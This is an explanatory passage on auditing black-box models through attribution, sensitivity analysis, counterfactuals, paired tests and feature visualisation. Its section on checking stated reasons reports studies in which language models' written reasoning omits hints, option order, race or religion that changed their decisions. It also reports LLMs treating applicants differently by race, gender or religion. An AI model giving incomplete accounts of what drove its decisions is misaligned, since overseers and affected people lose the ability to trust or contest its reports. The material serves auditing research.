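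Changing the definitions works best on the college example. If the target output is whether the model predicts 1, instead of the number it predicts, honours status gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and the other features get 0. Létoffé and colleagues made this change for six small trees and eliminated all 43 cases in which SHAP had scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The change does not prevent every misranking, because *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that they can also occur when every feature and the output are yes-or-no.

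Relevance is also a debatable standard for judging attributions. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a high income or a guarantor, and each is equally likely to be present or absent. For an applicant with a high income and no guarantor, the missing guarantor is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is −0.125. The negative score makes sense because someone who didn't know the applicant's income would think approval less likely after learning there was no guarantor.

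New definitions help less against the other theorems. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers conditional Shapley values only when features are independent. When features are correlated, these values can credit a feature the model ignores, so they are not linear, as the theorem requires. Fokkema and colleagues' result holds however a method removes features, so changing the reference or the type of removal cannot avoid it.

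## Sensitivity analysis over many cases

An analyst can use repeated queries to learn things about a model that attributions don't show. With a large sample of inputs, the analyst can also measure feature importance, which is how much the model relies on each feature over many cases. A bank might use this to decide which figures on an application form it most needs to verify.

### Changing one feature at a time

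In the simplest design, the analyst starts from a typical case and moves one feature at a time to its lowest and highest values, keeping the others fixed. For the average applicant, whose features are all 0.5, moving income from 0 to 1 raises the bank's score by 4 points. The same change raises it by 2 points for savings and 1 point for tenure.

These results are correct, but they don't reveal the interaction between income and savings, because the formula 4 × income + tenure + 2 × savings − 1 would give the same score in every test. The two formulas differ only when income and savings both change. For someone with no income, savings of 1 and average tenure, the bank's score is 0.5, while the other formula gives 1.5. The results also depend on the starting point. If the analyst had started from an applicant with no income, savings would have seemed to have no effect.

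Changing one feature at a time misses more of the possible inputs as the number of features grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the possible inputs as a cube. If each change starts from the centre and alters one feature, every tested point lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of a three-dimensional cube but only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one.

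In a review of 280 highly cited papers on scientific and engineering models, published from 2012 onwards, 41% of the papers used global methods, 34% changed one factor at a time, and 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. The review's summary table lists the one-at-a-time share as 42%, apparently leaving out the unclear cases. One-at-a-time changes are adequate for a linear model, whose slopes are the same everywhere, but only about 7% of the models were clearly linear.

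Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modellers still vary one factor at a time. Any change in the output must come from that factor, so the result is easy to interpret. Varying many factors together is also more likely to crash the model, or to show that its predictions are more uncertain than the modellers would like.

### Morris screening

The Morris method, published in 1991, keeps the one-at-a-time step but repeats it from many starting points. It takes random paths through the input space, changing one feature at each step and dividing the change in output by the size of the step, Δ:

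elementary effect of feature i = [f(x with xᵢ raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

In the bank's formula, the effect of income is 2 + 4 × savings, so it varies between 2 and 6 along the paths and averages 4. The effect of savings varies between 0 and 4 and averages 2, while the effect of tenure is always 1. A feature whose effects vary must either interact with another feature or have a nonlinear effect, though the variation doesn't show which. Analysts usually average the absolute values of the effects so that positive and negative ones don't cancel out.

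Each path takes one more query than there are features, so ten paths through 20 features take 210 queries. In *Position Paper*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) report that engineers commonly use a method like this, which takes little compute, to screen out unimportant inputs, then apply a more accurate method that needs more compute to the rest. They find much less discussion of such workflows in machine learning.

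### Sobol indices

The more expensive method is often Sobol's, which splits up the variance of the output. When the features are independent, any model splits into an average, a separate effect for each feature and a term for each combination of features. For the bank, this gives

score = 2.5 + 4(income − 0.5) + (tenure − 0.5) + 2(savings − 0.5) + 4(income − 0.5)(savings − 0.5)

A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. The terms after 2.5 therefore have variances of 16/12, 1/12, 4/12 and 16/144, which add up to 67/36, or about 1.86. Two indices summarise the result for each feature:

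first-order index = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

total index = E[Var(f | all features except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the value of feature i. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if we knew every other feature. It includes all the interactions that involve feature i.

| Source of variance | Variance | First-order index | Total index |
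|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4/3 | 0.716 | 0.776 |
| Tenure | 1/12 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Savings | 1/3 | 0.179 | 0.239 |
| Interaction of income and savings | 1/9 | 0.060 (share of variance) | Counted under both features |

The total indices add up to 1.06 because they count the interaction between income and savings twice, once for each. Shapley's formula divides it equally between the two, giving 0.746 for income, 0.045 for tenure and 0.209 for savings, which add up to 1.

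Savings therefore account for 18% to 24% of the variation in scores, yet they had an attribution of 0 when the refused applicant was compared with the average. Both figures are right, because this applicant's savings are average but savings vary a lot among applicants. Tenure, by contrast, accounts for under 5% of the variation but added 0.5 to this applicant's score, half as much as income took away.

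The indices also depend on the population. If every applicant had an income between 0.4 and 0.6, the first-order index of income would fall to 0.11 and that of savings would rise to 0.70, even though the formula had not changed. An importance score calculated for one group of applicants may be badly wrong for another.

To estimate the indices, analysts usually draw two random samples of N cases. For each feature, they copy the first sample and replace that feature's column with the one from the second. Running the model on both samples and all the copies takes N × (M + 2) queries, where M is the number of features. If N is 1,000, that is 5,000 queries for the loan example and 22,000 for a model with 20 features. The numerator of a feature's total index is half the average squared difference between the model's outputs for the first sample and for that feature's copy. If the model is slow,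 analysts can replace it with a faster approximation, but any errors in the approximation affect the indices.

A lender may care more about which side of the threshold a score falls on than about the score's variance. Scholbeck and colleagues describe Monte Carlo filtering, which sorts the outputs of random inputs into those inside and outside a region of interest. The lender could sort random applicants into approved and refused, then see which features differ most between the two groups.

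### Partial dependence and individual curves

An importance score gives the size of an effect but not its direction or shape. A partial dependence plot shows both, by setting one feature to the same value v in every case and averaging the outputs:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(case i with feature j set to v)

For savings, the bank's average score is 1.5 + 2v, a straight line from 1.5 to 3.5. With independent features, the variance of this line, here 1/3, is the numerator of the first-order Sobol index.

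The average can hide large differences between people, so *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation curve. The curve for savings is flat for an applicant with no income and rises by 4 points for one with an income of 1. The refused applicant's curve rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so it just reaches the threshold at the maximum savings. If the score were only the interaction term, 4(income − 0.5)(savings − 0.5), both partial dependence plots would be flat, but nearly every individual curve would slope up or down.

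Scholbeck and colleagues trace the decomposition behind Sobol's method to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work, and say that machine learning researchers later redeveloped part of it as partial dependence. They argue that methods for interpreting machine learning models are a form of sensitivity analysis, and that the two fields have duplicated each other's work. Some researchers have already applied sensitivity analysis methods to machine learning models, using Sobol indices to score regions of images and the Morris method to study a model that makes predictions from genomic data.

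### Reliance of the output and contribution to accuracy

Sobol indices describe which features influence a model's output, whether or not the output is accurate. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, measures how much a feature contributes to accuracy. The analyst takes cases with known outcomes, shuffles one feature's values among them and records how much the model's average error rises.

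Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that permutation importance is exactly twice the numerator of the total Sobol index when the model predicts perfectly, its features are independent and the error is squared. If the bank's score predicted some outcome perfectly, shuffling income would raise the average squared error by 2.89, shuffling savings by 0.89 and shuffling tenure by 0.17.

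With an imperfect model, the two measures can give completely different results. Suppose the bank added a number between 0 and 1 to each score according to the applicant's postcode, and postcodes had nothing to do with repayment or the other features. The postcode could account for as much of the variance as tenure and lift some applicants over the threshold. But its permutation importance would be zero, because shuffled postcodes would be just as unrelated to repayment as the original ones, so the average squared error would not change. An auditor looking for arbitrary treatment should therefore measure changes in the output, and a bank deciding which data to collect should measure changes in accuracy.

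Shapley's formula can also divide a model's accuracy among its features. Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE, which defines v(S) as the negative of the model's average loss (its error) when only the features in S are present. They caution that a high SAGE score is not by itself a reason to keep a feature when choosing a smaller set. SAGE also takes a lot of computation, so *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) computed it for simulated data with 10 features but not with 50.

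Another approach, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), retrains the model without the feature and compares the errors. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) object that this compares two different models, so it doesn't measure how much either relies on the feature. LOCO is better suited to finding out whether good predictions require the feature, but *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that the errors in LOCO and SAGE estimates depend on how far the fitted models fall short of the best possible ones.

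### Correlated features

Engineers can often set a simulation's inputs independently, but the features in machine learning data are usually correlated, so shuffling one creates inputs unlike those in the data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

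In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of 10 features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks. When two of the features with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the random forests and neural networks ranked both above the other three features with that weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. For the linear models, it still ranked every feature correctly.

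A second simulation, in which the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features, shows why. Where there were training data, a random forest's predictions depended little on the irrelevant feature. But hardly any cases combined a high value of one feature with a low value of the other, so the forest's predictions for such combinations came from distant cases and varied with both features. Shuffling created many of these combinations, which made the irrelevant feature look important.

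Borgonovo and colleagues found a more extreme case in a dataset of 506 Boston house prices, using a linear regression with interactions. Shuffling ZN, a feature describing how land is zoned, raised the average squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than if it had predicted the average price for every house. Keeping the shuffled values consistent with the other features reduced ZN's importance to 0.72. SHAP had the same problem. For a house with a predicted value of 6.0, it gave the tax rate a score of 448, using artificial inputs for which the model predicted values as low as −1,000. Random forests trained on the same data were much less affected.

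To keep the values consistent, the researchers rescaled the data to follow a normal distribution, predicted each feature from the others and shuffled only the prediction errors. When they generated replacement values by another method, ZN's importance was 54, about 75 times as high. Both methods rely on assumptions about how the features relate, and the choice of method can evidently change the result greatly.

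Conditional methods also lower the scores of correlated features. In the 10-feature simulation, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the true conditional importance of each of the two correlated features from 0.167 to 0.033, although their weights are still 1. This happens because each feature carries little information that the other lacks. LOCO has the same effect, because a retrained model can use one feature in place of the other.

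Partial dependence plots also use off-distribution inputs. Apley (2016) proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, as a replacement in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into short intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, set the feature to the upper end and then to the lower end, and take the difference between the outputs.
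3. Average the differences within each interval and add up the averages, starting from the lowest interval.

Suppose every applicant's savings closely matched their income. The average score would then be about 6 points higher for people with savings of 1 than for people with savings of 0, but much of this difference would be due to income. ALE attributes about 2 points to savings and 4 to income. Partial dependence gives the same totals for the bank's formula, but only by scoring applicants with no income and large savings, for whom a trained model might be unreliable. ALE also takes far fewer queries. With 1,000 cases, it needs 2,000 queries for each feature, while a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50,000.

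Zhu and Apley (2025) turn ALE into an importance score in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. They report that it ranks features similarly to permutation and Shapley methods when the model extrapolates well, and comes closer to the correct ranking than they do when the model extrapolates badly. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two simpler ALE scores of their own and found that neither matched the correct conditional values.

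The two papers disagree partly because they use different standards of correctness. One of Borgonovo and colleagues' ALE scores gave the two correlated features the same importance as the other features with a weight of 1. They count this as an error, whereas Zhu and Apley consider it desirable for a feature's importance in a linear model to depend on its own weight and variation, not on its correlations with other features. As with Shapley values, the right standard depends on the purpose. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise concludes that the marginal and conditional versions of SAGE answer different questions.

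An analyst who uses permutation importance should at least check what the model predicts for the shuffled cases. Predictions far outside the normal range, like the negative house prices, are a clear warning. Shuffling strongly correlated features together also helps, because it preserves the relationship between them.

### Importance across equally good models

Even an accurate importance score describes only one model. Because of the Rashomon effect, an equally good model may rely on different features, for instance by using the other of two features that always have the same value. Fisher and colleagues therefore measure importance across a whole set of good models. They start with the reliance of a single model on a feature or group of features:

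model reliance = average loss after shuffling / average loss before shuffling

A model's reliance on a feature can be measured by dividing its loss after the feature's values are shuffled by its loss before. A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. An analyst can choose a class of models and find the lowest and highest reliance among those whose loss is within a set margin of a reference model's. If even the highest value is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class has to rely on it.

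They applied this to COMPAS, using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They couldn't query COMPAS itself, so they studied a flexible class of models that predicted its violence scores, including models with a loss up to about 10% above the reference model's.

| Features shuffled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range across good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
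| Age, number of prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Some good models did not use race or sex at all, while for others shuffling them raised the loss by as much as 56%. All of them relied substantially on age, prior offences and the type of charge. This supports Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis, because a model can reproduce COMPAS scores well with or without race, but it doesn't show whether COMPAS itself uses race.

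Applying the ranges to COMPAS also requires assuming that at least one good model in the class relies on these features, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. The two groups of features are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Fisher and colleagues note that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race where arrest rates differ between racial groups for reasons other than crime.

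## Changing the inputs of a single decision

An investigator can find out what would change a decision by altering its inputs and running the model again. The difficulty is choosing which changes to test.

### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. The second application is a counterfactual. Ideally it differs from the real one as little as possible, so finding it is a minimisation problem:

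minimise λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the real case and x′ is the changed one. The first term penalises missing the target score, the second penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance between them. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the size of each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation (how far a typical person is from the median) and add up the results, so a change counts for more if people differ little on that feature.

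For the bank, this deviation is 0.25 for every feature. The search raises only the refused applicant's income, because raising income adds more to the score than raising savings by the same amount. It stops at a score of 2.45 when λ is 10, and at 2.495 when λ is 100, which is still a refusal. The analyst therefore has to aim slightly above 2.5 and check that the model approves the result. The smallest income that would get the applicant approved is 0.375.

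A different measure of distance can give a different answer:

| Measure of distance | Closest approved application (tenure stays at 1) |
|---|---|
| Sum of the scaled changes | Income 0.375, savings 0.5 |
| Straight-line distance | Income 0.361, savings 0.539 |
| Sum of the scaled changes, if the deviation for income were only 0.04 | Income 0.25, savings 1.0 |

The analyst also has to decide which changes to allow. Tenure is already at its maximum, so the search cannot raise it, and a search on real data would normally keep age fixed.

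Even a permitted change may be unrealistic by itself. If the applicant changed jobs to earn more, their tenure would fall to 0. An income of 0.375 would then give a score of only 1.5, and they would need an income of 0.625 to get the loan. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating changes in income together with changes in career.

### Several ways to reverse one refusal

Raising the applicant's savings from 0.5 to 1.0 would also reverse the refusal, even though savings had an attribution of 0 when measured against the average applicant. Many combinations of income and savings would reverse it too, such as an income of 0.3 with savings of 0.75.

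If the bank reports only the income of 0.375, the applicant won't learn that saving more would also be enough. For someone with a fixed salary, saving more might be the only practical option. Wachter and colleagues therefore say that several varied counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one.

A single counterfactual can also hide a mistake in the data. Suppose the applicant had savings of 1.0 but the bank recorded 0.5. Advice about income would not reveal the error. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect data errors, and propose letting people test a limited number of their own. An applicant who entered their true savings would then see the decision change.

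### Paired tests and Rotterdam's welfare model

In a counterfactual search, the investigator looks for any change to the inputs that reverses a decision. In a paired test, the investigator changes one chosen attribute, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the two outputs. Repeating this for many people shows whether the attribute tends to raise or lower the output.

Journalists ran paired tests on a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs to give each recipient a risk score between 0 and 1. The city referred the highest-scoring tenth for investigation.

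*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes a test of how gender affected the model's scores. The team made two copies of the model's training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. They did the same for other attributes and compared the results with the differences between real groups. "Flagged" here means scoring above the cut-off for the top tenth.

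| Attribute | Difference between real groups | Difference when only this attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women score 0.01 higher on average | Women score almost 0.02 higher |
| Parenthood | Parents are over-represented among those flagged by a factor of almost 1.7 | The factor is 1.09 for people with one child |
| Dutch language requirement | People who have not met it are almost twice as likely to be flagged | They are more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as people who met it 720 days ago |

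Comparing real groups understated the effect of gender, because women in the data had other characteristics that lowered their scores. It greatly overstated the effect of parenthood, because parents had other characteristics that raised theirs. Age had the largest effect of these attributes, and changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

Changing one input can understate an attribute's effect when other inputs carry the same information. About 20 of the model's inputs concerned language. When the team changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Changing only one of these measures would have understated how much language mattered.

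Some inputs have to change together. If a person is recorded as having no children, for example, their number of children must be zero. The team found more than 130 such rules, but following them still allowed some odd cases, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The training data, which PS News (2023) reported as 12,707 past investigations, included only 52 people under 27, so the model's high scores for young people rest on very few examples. The team got mostly similar results with artificial data, but that data imitated the same records, so it could not supply the missing examples.

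The tests show how the model used these attributes, but not whether higher scores matched higher rates of fraud, because Rotterdam withheld the results of the investigations. The city said it had found similar bias in its own tests and accepted the overall findings.

### Hiring tests on language models

Researchers have long tested employers for bias by sending them identical applications under different names, and now test language models the same way. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. With simple prompts that warned against bias, four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of no more than about 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture raised Mistral Small 24B's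 gap to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

Given the same company details, three leading commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The result of a paired test of a language model therefore applies only to the prompt tested, so an employer should test the exact prompt it uses to screen people.

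Removing names may not be enough to hide race from a model. In another test, Karvonen and Marks left the names out and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so this test gives less direct evidence about race than changing names does.

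The direction of the bias has changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job advertisements. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with typically White names 2.12 points more often. The 13 models released in 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured typically Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They found no significant difference between groups in any of 36 comparisons after correcting for multiple testing. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect they found for race. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models ranked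 them equal every time. But the models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties are weak evidence about the effect of race.

Those results concern names, but real applications can also signal gender through their wording. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, mostly older or smaller ones, to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, the male versions also contained words such as "decisive" where the female versions had words such as "empathetic".

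To separate the two causes, the researchers combined male and female names, titles and pronouns with both kinds of wording on 300 résumés. They tested four models, each in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior expert. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but the male name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four. Changing the name and the wording together would have exaggerated the effect of the name for most of these models.

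The instructions also mattered in Keita and colleagues' study. When they asked for a salary "based on the name only", the gap was usually larger, although the models still received the whole résumé. For Mistral acting as an ordinary recruiter, the gap rose from $2,088 to $4,846. Vohra and Ravikiran, by contrast, found that two rewordings of their hiring instructions made no detectable difference. One rewording had at first appeared to reverse the result because the groups had been given different applications.

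### Checking a model's stated reasons

Paired tests can check whether a language model's explanation of its own decision leaves out something that affected the decision. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice questions to steer models towards a particular answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that answer but never mentioned the order in their written reasoning.

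Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, mention such influences more often, though far from always. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which, when a hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young gave 12 open models 498 questions, with and without six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is difficult, and three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

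A user who sees only a model's final answer would miss most acknowledgements. In a keyword search, Young found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers.

The same problem occurs in realistic decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they altered the candidate's apparent race or gender. Neither race nor gender ever appeared as a factor in the model's reasoning.

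Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. One language model suggests factors that might matter, and another program changes each factor in hundreds or thousands of applications. The researchers report a factor if it significantly shifts decisions but the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changes. In loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, yet cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. For one applicant, it called the same debt-to-income ratio too high in one version of the application and acceptable in the other. Gemma 3 27B approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often.

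Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. If so, another response might mention the hint. They told small models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and sampled many responses. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90%, but for two others it stayed below 50%. Sampling more responses made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

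Their distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who receives one explanation and wants to know whether their name or religion affected the decision. Changing that detail and running the model again is a better check.

### How many repeats are enough

Rotterdam's model gives the same score every time for the same input, so querying it once with each version of a person's data shows exactly how the change affects their score. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. Vohra and Ravikiran note that setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the problem but does not always remove it.

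To test a single application, the investigator has to run each version many times. Suppose the model says yes with a probability of about p, and the change shifts this probability by d. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

runs. If p is 50%, a shift of 20 points takes about 100 runs of each version, a shift of 5 points takes 1,600, and a shift of 2 points takes 10,000.

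Testing many different applications is a better way to find out whether a model favours a group than repeating a few. In a side experiment, Keita and colleagues collected 784 salary estimates from GPT-4o-mini, but from only eight résumés. They estimated the effect of a male name and pronouns at $63, with an uncertainty interval from −$563 to +$729, which is too wide to be useful.

With yes-or-no decisions, only pairs in which the two versions get different decisions show a preference. If a share q of pairs get different decisions and the overall gap between the groups is d, the test needs roughly 8 × q / d² pairs. When q is 6%, detecting a gap of 2 percentage points takes about 1,200 pairs, and detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 4,800.

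A single changed decision is weak evidence of a preference for one group. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, 1,396 of 24,024 pairs got different decisions. The White-sounding name got the favourable decision in 953 of these pairs, and the Black-sounding name did in the other 443. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by the total, gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points.

Testing many attributes also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, 36 comparisons would yield about two significant results even if no attribute had any effect. Arcuschin and colleagues guard against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of factors they test.

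If a test finds no effect, the investigator can check its sensitivity by adding a known one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but they measured a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, with an error range that included zero. The test could therefore have missed a real gap of 0.10 places.

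## Visualising what units in an image network respond to

Attribution and sensitivity analysis relate a model's inputs to its outputs without examining the steps in between. With full access to an image network, an investigator can also find out which pictures make a single unit respond. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at certain angles. Investigators can do the same with an artificial network by searching through real photographs or by creating an image from scratch. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reviews both methods.

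### Real photographs

The simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the photographs with the highest activations, often the top nine. If all nine show dogs, the unit may be a dog detector.

A guess about what a unit responds to, based on the nine photographs that activate it most, can easily be wrong. If they all show birds on branches, the unit could be responding to the birds or to the branches. Occlusion helps here, because an investigator can cover the bird and see whether the unit's activation falls. The nine photographs may also show only one of several things that excite the unit, and the collection may have no pictures that would reveal the others.

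### Images made by optimisation

The second method, activation maximisation, searches for the image x that gives the highest activation a(x). It starts from random noise, calculates the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel, and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of a

The method then repeats this step many times, much as in training a network, except that it changes the image instead of the weights.

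Without further constraints, the result usually looks like nothing at all. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network called CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper but that people see as noise. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x), called a regulariser, and maximise

a(x) − R(x)

The penalty might grow with extreme pixel values or with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Another approach is to blur the image a little at every step, or to shift, rotate or rescale it, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.

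Even then, an image for "bell pepper" often contains several scattered fragments of pepper, and the image alone doesn't show why. The network may have learned only local details such as shiny green skin, or it may have learned the whole shape, but changing pixels one by one makes it easier to add more skin than to draw a complete pepper.

Adding a second network, called a generator, produces far more lifelike images. The generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the search looks for the list whose picture activates the unit most. But the generator learned from photographs what whole objects look like, so a complete pepper may reflect the generator's training and not what the unit responds to. Stronger constraints make the image easier to recognise, but they also make it harder to tell how much of it comes from the unit.

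The image may also fail to show everything a unit responds to. A face-detecting unit in CaffeNet responds to both human and lion faces, yet searches from different random starting points often end with similar images. To get more varied images, researchers can start from the averages of different groups of photographs, or make the search favour images that differ from one another, but nobody has a principled answer to how different they should be.

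The other is selectivity. An image that excites the unit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the one for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. To find what is distinctive about a unit, researchers can maximise its share of the layer's activation instead:

share of unit i = e^(aᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼ)

An activation atlas applies activation maximisation to combinations of units. Researchers run many photographs through the network and record the activations of a whole layer for each. They arrange these patterns on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together, divide the map into a grid, and average the patterns in each cell. They then use activation maximisation to generate an image for each average. The atlas gives an overview of what a layer distinguishes, but an average may not match any real photograph, and flattening so many dimensions into two distorts some distances.

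Unlike a heat map, which starts from one photograph, these pictures all start from a unit and show what excites it in general. They don't show how strongly the unit responded to a particular photograph.

### Testing synthetic images

Several experiments, including one that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2021, found that people often struggle to make sense of synthetic images. The network may also process these images differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, a 2014 image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied heavily. They used the units of its last layer because each stands for one known class.

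If a synthetic image of a cat shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured this with the rank correlation between two images' activations in a layer. They rescaled the correlations so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

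The score was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third, and other similarity measures gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. Differences in the earliest layers matter little, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. Differences in the middle layers are more worrying, because units there respond to parts of objects, and a good synthetic image of a cat should have the same parts as a real cat. But the test covered only one visualisation method and only last-layer units, so it is weaker evidence about images made for units in earlier layers.

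### What the extremes reveal about the rest

The same paper also proves how little anyone can infer from a unit's extremes alone. Suppose a perfect visualisation method supplies the image that excites a unit most, the image that excites it least, and both activations, and the user tries to predict the unit's activation for a new image. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues show that for neural networks in general, including those trained in the standard way to fit their data, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any unit, there is another with the same two extremes on which the method is wrong by at least half the range.

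The bank's formula has the same difficulty. It gives its highest score, 7, to an applicant with 1 for every feature, and its lowest, 0, to an applicant with zeros. So does this formula:

score = 0.7 × income + 5.6 × tenure + 0.7 × savings

The refused applicant scores 2.0 under the real formula and about 6.1 under this one. Someone who knew only the two extremes couldn't tell which one the applicant was closer to.

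| What the user knows about the unit | Can the extremes guarantee a good prediction of its activation? | Can they guarantee which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It never falls as an input rises | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs | No | No |
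| It is linear in a single input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

These are worst-case results, and real units may behave better. They also assume that the user sees only the extremes. An investigator can add photographs that excite the unit weakly or moderately, which would immediately distinguish the two formulas above.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond strongly to things that seem to have nothing in common. The best-known example is a unit in Inception-V1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Pictures of such units are hard to use, because knowing that this unit was active isn't enough to tell whether the network had detected a cat or a car.

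The leading explanation has been superposition, the theory that networks pack in more concepts than they have units. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, describes it as storing extra features in directions that are almost at right angles. A simplified version with four units shows how this could work. Each concept switches on two of them: "cat" uses units 1 and 2, "car" uses units 1 and 3, and so on. Four units form six pairs, so they can represent six concepts. A later unit can detect cats by computing

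unit 1 + unit 2 − 1

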